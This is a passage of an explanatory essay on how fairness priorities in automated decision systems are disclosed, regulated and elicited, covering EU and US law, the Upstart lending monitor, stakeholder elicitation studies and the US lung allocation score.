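The court went further in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how it had reached that result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because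 she could not understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be.

The ruling also limits trade secrecy as a legal defence. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law may not automatically refuse access whenever disclosure would reveal a secret. An applicant therefore gets some of the benefit of confidential review, because someone outside the company examines the material even if the applicant sees only a summary.

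Whether this duty covers a fairness weight depends on how the organisation used the weight. The lender that set a threshold of 0.87 for group A and 0.67 for group B refused a group A applicant with an 85% chance of repaying because of group membership. Group membership is personal data, so an honest account of how different data would have changed the decision should include it. The same applicant would learn much less from a lender that had used a weight to choose between two finished models. That lender made its choice before the application, and could accurately explain how the chosen model treated the applicant's income and debts without mentioning the rejected model.

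### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish outcomes but not the reasons behind them. Employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool and state which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

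The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of a selection rate.

In the hiring example with 100 people in each group, the tool selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so group B's impact ratio was 0.40. When the builder equalised the false positive rates by selecting 12 more unqualified people from group B, its selection rate rose to 32% and its impact ratio to 0.64. The ratio on the employer's website would look better after the change, although precision in group B had fallen from 80% to 50%. The published summary would also not show that the original tool gave qualified people in both groups an equal chance of selection. The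 law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that wants to publish a better one has an incentive to aim for demographic parity.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove widespread lawbreaking, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

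Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to write impact assessments, which the attorney general could demand and which might have recorded fairness priorities. Legislators delayed the law until June 2026, and President Trump criticised it in a December 2025 order against state AI regulation. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from 1 January 2027.

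The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Organisations will have to tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions such as hiring or lending, explain adverse decisions in plain language, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. A rejected applicant in Colorado will therefore have a better way to appeal than one in New York City, but will not learn the selection rates or the fairness objectives.

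### Federal purchases of language models

President Trump's July 2025 executive order on federal purchasing, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, distinguishes between hidden and visible value judgements. It applies to the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology, and its description of the problem includes the manipulation of racial or sexual representation.

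In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain at least four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model, system or data, instructions and other resources for users, and a way for users to report output that breaks the rules. Agencies can also ask about training, the hidden instructions that steer the model, its bias tests and changes made by other companies. The order tells the budget office to avoid requiring disclosure of "specific model weights" where practicable, but there the phrase means the model's internal parameters, which would reveal far more than two or three fairness weights.

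Suppose a vendor sells an agency a chatbot that summarises job applications, and instructs the chatbot to mention equal numbers of men and women among the strongest candidates. The vendor risks breaking the neutrality rule if it hides this instruction, but the exception may apply if users can easily read it. Even then, the instruction could violate discrimination law. The order does not cover ordinary scoring models for loans or job applications, because they are not large language models.

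The principle is sensible whatever one thinks of the order's politics, since an agency can't judge values that haven't been disclosed to it. But the order does not treat all values alike. A model that minimises average error also favours the largest group, and its vendor is unlikely to regard that as an ideological judgement that needs disclosing.

### A stated weight as evidence of intent

For hiring and lending in the United States, the larger issue is the legal risk of disclosing a weight. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that has unequal effects without enough justification. If an employer publishes a weight of 0.6 on racial parity, a rejected applicant's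 lawyer can use it as evidence of disparate treatment because it shows that the employer considered race.

The clearest prohibition dates from 1991, when Congress banned the practice of reporting job seekers' aptitude test results as ranks within their own racial group. The US Employment Service had been doing this, so two people with the same raw score could get different ranks. An employer may not adjust test scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring tool counts as an employment test, separate thresholds for men and women are illegal, whatever the reason for them. The planner in Rambachan and colleagues' model, who applies a threshold of 0.5 to one group and 0.4 to the other, would break this rule if the groups were racial.

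*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) extended the risk to employers that react to results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and found that the results would leave no Black candidate eligible for the vacancies. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that unequal results alone don't justify taking such a step because of race, and that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

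University admissions show how the law can penalise disclosing how much weight a factor gets. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave applicants from certain minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. On the same day it upheld the policy of the university's law school, which considered race without giving it a fixed number of points. For the next twenty years, a university that wanted to consider race was safer if it never stated how much race counted. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the undergraduate case, preferred a fully disclosed programme to similar results achieved through "winks, nods, and disguises".

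The court largely removed that advantage in 2023, when it ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Neither used a fixed number of points for race. The majority objected, among other things, that courts could not measure the universities' goals and that race worked against some applicants. The ruling concerned universities, not employers, and none of these cases involved a predictive model, but lawyers expect challengers to cite the ruling elsewhere. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to bring a claim of employment discrimination.

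In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. The president cannot repeal Title VII, and employees and some states can still sue over unequal results. But federal agencies are now less likely to act against an employer whose model selects few Black applicants, and they may scrutinise one that discloses a weight on racial parity.

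Keeping the weight secret gives an organisation limited protection. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal documents, and a weight in the training code serves as evidence just as well as one published on a website. Secrecy mainly makes a lawsuit less likely. An employer that refuses to write down any priority avoids creating that evidence, but will also find it harder to show that it had a lawful reason for choosing its model.

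### Adjustments that may remain lawful

Several legal scholars think builders have become too nervous. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that noticing race while designing a model is different from preferring people because of their race. Her argument can be put this way:

1. Building a model involves many choices, such as its target, its data and its inputs.
2. No single combination of these choices is the neutral one that gives each applicant a rightful result.
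3. A builder who changes a choice to remove an unfair disadvantage therefore does not take anything away from people who would have done better under another version.
4. Such a change need not count as disparate treatment, even if the builder checked its effects by race.

*Ricci* gives this argument some support. The firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, but the court said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone. Title VII also supports it, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact if it refuses an alternative practice that serves its needs with less unequal effects. Emily Black and colleagues build on this rule in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). They note that many models can usually predict an outcome about equally well, and argue that companies should have to search for the ones with smaller disparities.

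A critic can answer that an employer that picks model B over model A because of its racial results has still decided because of race, and that some applicants lose a job as a result. The reply depends on how much accuracy the employer gives up and whether anyone had a settled expectation of the earlier result. The employer can defend B without mentioning race if it predicts as well as A, but if B is clearly worse, the racial objective must be the reason for choosing it. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) discusses defending such adjustments as voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed some employers in 1979 and 1987, but the 2023 ruling makes relying on those precedents riskier.

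The legally safest adjustments do not change any individual's score. For example, training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of medical costs helps sicker patients of every race. Choosing between equally accurate models is also relatively safe, while adding a racial fairness term to the training loss is more open to dispute. Setting separate thresholds for each group is the riskiest method, and Congress has banned it for employment tests. A weight of 0.6, disclosed without explanation, could describe any of the last three methods. An American employer that discloses a weight should therefore state where it entered the process, whether the tool uses group membership to score applicants, and how much accuracy the employer gave up.

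### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The most detailed public argument about that last number concerned Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, claimed that Upstart's use of educational data could make loans more expensive for graduates of a historically Black university. Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

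The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white applicants. It then found a less discriminatory alternative that narrowed the gap but was slightly less accurate. Upstart did not adopt it, and the two sides disagreed about whether a lender must accept any loss of accuracy. The monitor suggested treating two models as comparable if their performance differed by no more than the normal uncertainty of the measurement. Upstart was concerned that even a small loss of accuracy matters to a business that depends on predicting defaults. The final report did not resolve the disagreement.

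Suppose the lender's current model has an accuracy score of 0.710, with an uncertainty range from 0.700 to 0.720, and approves Black applicants at 80% of the rate for white applicants. An alternative scores 0.705 and raises the ratio to 85%. Under the monitor's test, the two models are comparable because 0.705 is within the range, so the lender should choose the fairer one. The lender can answer that 0.705 is still the best estimate of the alternative's accuracy, and that several such losses in a row would add up to a large one.

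A lender that refuses this alternative gives up a five-point gain in the approval ratio to keep half a point of accuracy. If it values both in proportion, it counts one point of accuracy as worth more than ten points of the ratio. Readers who can see the results for both models can work this out even if the lender never states a weight.

No law required Upstart to enter this arrangement, and the reports did not include the model itself. But they described the fairness measure, the rejected alternative and each side's reasons, so regulators, competitors and borrowers' advocates could follow the disagreement. A New York City audit summary would have shown only the approval ratio. A European bias profile would have shown the company's chosen measure and limit, but only to the authorities.

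## Ways of asking people for weights

The draft European standard lets each provider choose its own fairness measures, and American law mainly restricts what employers may do. Neither sets out how an organisation could arrive at a weight it can defend. One way is elicitation, a structured way of finding out people's priorities. In some methods people compare objectives, in others they choose between finished models, and in others they negotiate. The choice of method matters because the same person can give different priorities under different methods.

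### Comparing objectives in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process, participants see two objectives at a time and say which matters more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the method in the 1970s, and the organisation that runs US organ allocation has used it in a survey about donor lungs.

Suppose a participant judges equal opportunity to be 3 times as important as predictive parity and 5 times as important as demographic parity. She judges predictive parity to be twice as important as demographic parity. An analyst enters her answers in a table and fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions.

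| | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Predictive parity | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Demographic parity | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the first row gives the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

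Her answers are slightly inconsistent. She said equal opportunity is 3 times as important as predictive parity, which is 2 times as important as demographic parity. That implies equal opportunity is 6 times as important as demographic parity, but she said 5. To measure the inconsistency, the analyst multiplies each number in a row by the weight of its column, adds up the results and divides by the row's own weight. This gives 3.004, whereas perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of objectives. The analyst then calculates an index, (3.004 − 3)/(3 − 1), or 0.002, and divides it by 0.58, the average index for tables of this size filled in at random. The final figure is 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.10. If she had called equal opportunity and demographic parity equally important, the final figure would have been 0.32, and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider her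 answers.

The check detects contradictions but not misunderstandings. Someone who confused equal opportunity with demographic parity throughout would get the same score as someone who understood both. The number of questions also grows quickly, from three for three objectives to 28 for Rahman and colleagues' eight measures.

### Asking about a stated range

A bigger problem is the question itself. "How important is equal opportunity compared with demographic parity?" has no definite meaning until people know how much of each is at stake. Suppose the models available to an employer have these gaps:

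| Objective | Gap, worst to best model | Weight from "how important?" | Points for the swing | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 3 to 2 points | 0.65 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Predictive parity | 12 to 4 points | 0.23 | 50 | 0.29 |
| Demographic parity | 35 to 5 points | 0.12 | 100 | 0.59 |

If the employer normalised each gap by its range and applied the first set of weights, narrowing the equal opportunity gap by one point would count more than five times as much as narrowing the demographic parity gap by 30 points. Few people who say equal opportunity matters more would want that.

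Swing weighting fixes the question by including each objective's range. The participant imagines a model with the worst gap on all three objectives and says which gap she would most like to move to its best value. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. She then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each score by the total, 170 in this example, to get the weights.

The weights have reversed, although her values have hardly changed. She gave 20 points to a difference of one percentage point in equal opportunity, and 100 points to a difference of 30 percentage points in demographic parity, or about 3.3 points per percentage point. She still considers a percentage point of equal opportunity six times as important. Equal opportunity gets a low weight only because the employer's models barely differ on it.

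Swing weights go out of date if the builder finds a model whose results fall outside the original range. They also treat every point within a range as equally valuable, though someone might care more about reducing a gap from 35 to 25 than from 15 to 5. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when a range changed. An organisation that publishes swing weights should also publish the ranges, because a weight's effect depends on its range.

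### Choosing between models

Another approach, metric elicitation, has participants choose between two models at a time instead of stating ratios. A program then works out which weights would explain their choices. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the method on people. Ten participants, all in their twenties, compared tools for diagnosing cancer. Each screen showed how many cancers each of two tools would find and miss among 100 patients, and how many healthy people it would clear and wrongly flag.

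The method assumes that each person has a hidden weight w and prefers the tool with the higher score:

score = w × (healthy people cleared) + (1 − w) × (cancers found)

For someone with that weight, the best tool flags every patient whose predicted chance of cancer is at least w. Finding the weight therefore means finding the person's favourite threshold. The program begins with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and asks the person to choose between each of the four neighbouring pairs. A person who prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5 must have a favourite between 0 and 0.5, so the program divides that range into four and asks again. Five rounds, or 20 choices, narrow the weight to a range about 0.03 wide.

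Six of the ten participants had a weight of 0.125 or 0.141, which makes missing a cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. Each participant then made 15 more choices. The recovered weights predicted at least 87% of these choices for nine people and 73% for the other. Everyone knew which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, which is a reason to doubt the ratios people give in Saaty's method. However, Ali and colleagues did not compare the weights with a simpler method, and a rule such as "choose the tool that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same choices.

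These questions involved no groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had already worked out how to add them. Their hidden formula has the form

cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups)

and the program recovers its parts in three stages:

1. It offers pairs of models that treat every group identically. All the gaps are zero, so the choices reveal only how bad the person considers each type of error.
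2. It gives one group a model that makes the same decision about everybody, such as rejecting them all, and varies the results for the other group. The program then always knows which group has the higher error rate. It subtracts the costs it found in the first stage, and what remains shows how bad the person considers each gap.
3. It guesses values of λ, works out which results would best suit a person with each value, and asks the participant to choose between them until it has closed in on the right one.

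The researchers tested this on simulated people with randomly generated preferences, using two to five groups and two to five possible outcomes, and recovered the preferences closely. With two groups and two outcomes, their formula requires roughly 550 choices at the precision they used, which could tire real people. They also assumed that people answer wrongly only when two models are almost equally good. A real job applicant might find it hard to judge a tool that rejects every woman, and the answer might not show much about how the applicant regards a gap of five points.

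The formula also counts a ten-point gap as exactly twice as bad as a five-point gap. Hiranandani (2021) acknowledges in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* that this can be too restrictive, and extends the method to quadratic formulas, which can give large gaps disproportionately more weight.

The thesis suggests asking groups of ethicists or other decision-makers. The 2020 paper also suggests running two versions of an internet service and treating users' engagement as their preference, but what keeps people on a website may have nothing to do with what they consider fair. The program will recover a weight from anyone's choices, so it cannot show that the right people made them.

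### A food charity's voting models

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year consulting the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. It matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that feed people, and volunteers deliver it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

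The study had 23 participants: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each saw pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and five other characteristics, and chose who should get the food. After 40 to 50 choices, a program estimated the weights on these characteristics that best explained that person's choices. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, giving points to each characteristic, and compare it with the learned model on new cases. Of the 15 who made this comparison, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

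The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. A staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but choosing between pairs made her think about daily operations, and the model learned from her choices gave more importance to travel time. She decided the learned model was closer to what mattered in practice. A participant from a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his choices and his learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. A person's past choices are therefore not always the best evidence of the priorities they would endorse.

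Each final model votes on every donation by ranking all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought it should depend on a person's role. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and eight recipient organisations, each staff member's model has about five times as many votes as each recipient's. A staff member sees the 12 highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

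The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the staff had done.

| Result | Staff | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

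In the simulation, food reached recipients further down the list without longer drives, which suggests that the staff's habits had been neither fair nor efficient. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each recipient could handle, but it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who usually knew nothing about how the food arrived, so employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white. The participants who gave staff nearly half the votes were also dividing power among themselves, and the clients had no opportunity to object.

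Disclosing the models had mixed effects. Staff learned that they disagreed with one another about poverty and the size of organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. One volunteer thought the system was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to income and access to food. The charity could not describe this system with one published list of weights, because 23 models rank the recipients and the votes depend on the alternatives. It could publish each group's average weights and share of the votes, along with the Borda rule.

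### Negotiating over fairness measures

In *EARN Fairness* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked people to choose fairness measures and then agree on them. The name stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Eighteen people with no background in AI first spent an hour alone with a program that explained eight measures, using a credit-scoring model and real applicants' records. Each person ranked their three favourite measures and set limits on how much unfairness to tolerate.

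Seven people gave first place to conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as the same type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which, as the program measured it, requires the decision to stay the same if only a person's recorded age, sex or foreign worker status changes. Five chose consistency, which requires similar applicants to get the same result. These counts include two people who could not choose between counterfactual fairness and consistency. Nobody put demographic parity first. Opinions on the limits varied even more, and only two of the 18 people set the same three limits.

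The popularity of counterfactual fairness shows a weakness in asking people directly. Participants liked its clarity, but a model that never uses an applicant's sex automatically passes this version of the test, even if it uses other details that reveal the applicant's sex. One participant noticed that changing protected characteristics hardly affected the results, although approval rates still differed between age groups.

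The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team would have disagreements to discuss. One person did not attend. The researchers asked for unanimous agreement and otherwise stayed out of the discussion.

- The first team eliminated unpopular measures by majority vote until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It agreed to use the first and keep the second for complaints.
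- In the second team, everyone explained their favourites and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It eventually put conditional statistical parity first and added both counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups.
- The third team held a debate, which two people dominated. It chose the same pair of measures as the first team, but in the opposite order.

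Luo and colleagues conclude, correctly, that lay people can reach a consensus without experts, but a builder could not train a model from these agreements. "Use this measure first and that one as a backup" does not specify how much of the first to give up for an improvement in the second, as a weight would. The teams agreed partly by leaving that trade-off open. They would have had to settle it if they had been choosing between actual models with different results.

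### Letting people define the whole test

Someone has to decide which groups to compare before anyone weighs a measure. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) also let lay people make that decision. Participants again studied a credit model. They chose the characteristics on which it should not discriminate and ranked them, matched each with a fairness measure or invented one, set a limit for each pair, and finally reconsidered their ranking.

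The 26 participants chose a much wider range of characteristics than experts usually do. They selected six each on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Twenty-one chose sex, 21 chose foreign worker status, and 20 chose age. Fifteen chose telephone ownership, which some considered irrelevant to creditworthiness. Twenty participants used different fairness measures for different characteristics. Of the 128 pairs, 28 used a custom measure, and nobody chose demographic parity.

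Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities after working through the measures. Most moved a single characteristic, usually within their top three. This is modest evidence that people form some of their priorities while answering, so an organisation should let them revise their answers. The result may understate the effect, because participants never saw a model built to their specifications.

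Their limits were strict, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and about 3% for equal error rates between foreign workers and others. Such limits may be impossible to meet at the same time, or even to check. The test data covered 200 applicants, and in a group of 20, one decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points.

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 participants but left four out of the results because they thought fairness meant judging everyone on their ability to repay, and the study was about unequal outcomes. That is reasonable in a study with a defined question, but a bank that did the same in a real consultation would be silencing people who disagreed with how it had framed the issue.

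### Combining the answers

The method used to combine people's weights can decide the result. In the cancer study, participants weighted a missed cancer from about 2 to about 31 times as heavily as a false alarm. Averaging the ten weights gives a ratio of 5.5, while averaging the ten ratios gives 10.6. The geometric mean of the ratios, which users of Saaty's method usually take, is 7.0. Each of these three results would lead to a different threshold.

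An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a group gives the selection-rate gap a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which nobody proposed. An organisation that publishes only the average makes a divided group look moderate. It should also publish the spread, broken down by stakeholder group if the groups are large enough to protect people's privacy.

The result also depends on how many people from each group are asked. The employer in the earlier example chooses model A when the weight on the selection-rate gap is below 0.35 and model B when it is above. If 30 recruiters favour a weight of 0.2 and 10 applicants favour 0.7, the average over all 40 people is 0.325, so the employer picks A. If each group counts equally, the average is 0.45, so it picks B. When averaging over all the people asked, the employer could get either result by choosing how many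 recruiters to invite.

Voting avoids averaging, but the winner can depend on which other options are included. Suppose three people favour a weight of 0.3 and two favour 0.6. By the totals for the three hiring models, the first three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, B wins with 7 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2. If the employer withdraws C, which nobody ranked first, A beats B by three votes to two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two options should not depend on a third.

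In *EARN Fairness*, for example, Luo and colleagues suggest that if negotiations fail, a program could award 3, 2 and 1 points to each person's top three measures. Based on their participants' rankings, conditional statistical parity would win with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. But the last two both measure individual fairness, which half of the participants put first. If only the higher-ranked of these two counts for each person, individual fairness also gets 36 points, so the clear victory came partly from how the researchers had divided up the options.

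### Who has the authority to decide

None of these calculations gives the participants any authority. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) distinguishes between social choice, which adds up people's preferences mathematically, and participatory democracy, which involves citizens in civic decisions. Organisations can describe either one as participation. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), such projects lack shared principles, so readers can learn little from the label alone about how much power people had.

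| Method | Who takes part | What they produce | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Many people, answering separately | Individual weights | The organisation that ran it |
| Negotiating panel | Representatives of the affected groups | An agreement or a deadlock | The panel, if the organisation has promised to accept its agreement |
| Citizens' jury | A small group of residents, chosen by lot | A recommendation with reasons | The public body that commissioned it |

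A survey can reach the most people, and it is the only one of the three methods that can measure how common a priority is. But respondents only supply information. The organisation writes the questions, picks the ranges, combines the answers and can ignore the result.

A negotiating panel can have power because its members can refuse to agree. The agreement is fair only to those represented on the panel, and confident speakers may dominate, as they did in the third *EARN Fairness* team. The panel also needs a rule for deadlocks, because if the organisation's own choice takes effect whenever talks fail, the organisation has little reason to compromise.

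Members of a citizens' jury hear from experts and affected people, question them and deliberate, usually for several days. They have time to learn what a false discovery rate is, and most have no personal stake in the outcome. That makes a jury a good choice when a city is setting priorities for a welfare model and the public is affected by both the model's mistakes and the money it saves. But a jury chosen by lot may include few or no welfare applicants. It also has no authority to bind the city, so elected officials should commit beforehand to adopting its recommendation or explaining publicly why not.

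For a private employer, a panel that includes applicants' representatives is probably more realistic, with a survey to check whether the representatives' priorities are widely shared. Whichever method an organisation uses, it still needs to publish its reasons and let people appeal, as accountability for reasonableness requires.

### Recording the agreement

Curto and Comim propose the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), a process that would turn consultation into a continuing record. It has nine stages, numbered 0 to 8. At stage 0, the development team studies the setting and possible harms, identifies everyone the system would affect and seeks explicit agreement on its fairness objectives. The next stages cover users' needs, the team's own biases, the design, the data and the model. Stage 6 is testing for the risks the team has identified. At launch, the organisation publishes indicators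 of whether the system is meeting the agreed objectives. It then monitors the system and repeats the process whenever it revises or retunes the model.

At each stage, the organisation would also disclose minimum information about its fairness decisions, including the trade-offs it accepted. This fits the evidence on elicitation well, because a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how it was chosen. A useful record would include who took part and who declined, the exact questions and ranges, the spread of the answers, the rule for combining them, and any changes people made after seeing results. Outsiders could then work out whether a different rule or mix of participants would have led to another model.

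Curto and Comim warn that powerful participants may disregard vulnerable groups, and that a company may use consultation to make an earlier decision look legitimate, which they call "participation washing". They would therefore count participation as effective only if the system meets the agreed objectives and the participants judge the process a success.

As a safeguard, they say the outcome should at least satisfy demographic parity, whatever the stakeholders agree on. This would protect minorities from a bad bargain, but it also settles in advance one of the main questions the stakeholders are supposed to discuss. None of the 26 people in the lay assessment study chose demographic parity. Nobody has tested the full process on a real system, so it is unclear how often stakeholders would reach an agreement or how long it would take.

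## Published weights for donor lungs in the United States

American transplant officials set priorities for donor lungs through a process similar to the one Curto and Comim propose. They surveyed patients and professionals, debated the answers in committee, simulated the results and published the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for allocating organs. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network, whose board and committees include doctors and patients. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible candidates, and their hospitals receive offers in that order.

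### How the score works

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked candidates for donor lungs by their composite allocation score, a weighted total out of 100. The OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights.

| Part of the score | Who gains from it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | People likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 |
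| Post-transplant outcomes | People likely to live long after one | 25 |
| Candidate biology | People whom few donors match because of blood type, antibodies or height (5 points each) | 15 |
| Patient access | People under 18 (20 points) and people who once donated an organ (5 points) | 25 |
| Placement efficiency | People whose hospital is close to the donor's | 10 |

For each part, a formula called a rating scale turns facts about the candidate into a number from 0 to 1, which the computer multiplies by the points. The first part uses a steep curve:

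waiting list points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is a statistical model's estimate of how many days the candidate would live in the next year without a transplant. A candidate expected to live the whole year gets no points, one expected to live half of it gets 4.2, and one expected to live a tenth of it gets 17.8. Points for survival after a transplant increase linearly and equal 25 × (expected days alive in the next five years) / 1,826.

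The two parts have equal weights, but a day of life does not count equally in both. For a candidate expected to live half a year without new lungs, losing one of those days adds as many points as gaining 3.4 days after the operation. For a candidate expected to live the whole year, losing a day adds as many points as gaining 0.7 days after the operation. A reader could not learn this from the weights alone, because the difference comes from the rating scales.

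The OPTN classifies the points for biology, children and past donors as equity, and the other three parts as utility, which covers both medical benefit and system efficiency. The original weights gave 40 points to equity and 60 to utility. This classification is debatable, since many people would call it fair to help those closest to death first. If urgency counted as equity, the split would be 65 to 35. An organisation that publishes a single figure for "fairness" can change it substantially by relabelling one criterion.

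### The priorities in the old rules

The previous system sorted candidates by distance and blood type instead of giving those factors weights. It divided the area around the donor's hospital into six zones, the first with a radius of 250 nautical miles (about 290 miles), and offered the lungs to everyone suitable in one zone before moving to the next. Within each zone, it sorted candidates by age group and blood type, and then by a lung allocation score from 0 to 100 that combined urgency with expected survival. A very ill patient 251 nautical miles away could therefore rank below a much healthier one 249 nautical miles away.

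Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked out the implicit weights in these rules. They took the rankings of candidates for 5,913 adult donors in 2018 and looked for the formula that best reproduced them:

priority = 0.040 × (lung allocation score) − 0.007 × (distance in nautical miles) − 1.601 if the candidate is under 12 ± 1.008 for blood type

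The last term is positive if the candidate's blood type is identical to the donor's and negative if it is only compatible. Being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor counted as much as about 25 points of the lung allocation score. The formula's rankings closely matched the real ones, but Stewart and colleagues caution that the weights may not reflect what policymakers intended.

To compare the factors, the researchers multiplied each coefficient by the full range of its factor's values. The largest distance in the data was 4,415 nautical miles, so distance could change a candidate's priority by up to 30.9, out of a total of 38.4 for all four factors. This calculation is the source of the OPTN's later statement to its lung committee that distance had 81% of the weight in the old policy. But hospitals seldom send lungs that far, and the same coefficients give very different percentages over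 shorter ranges.

| Factor | Share over 4,415 nautical miles | Share over 1,000 | Share over 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81% | 48% | 32% |
| Medical priority | 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Blood type | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| Age | 4% | 11% | 15% |

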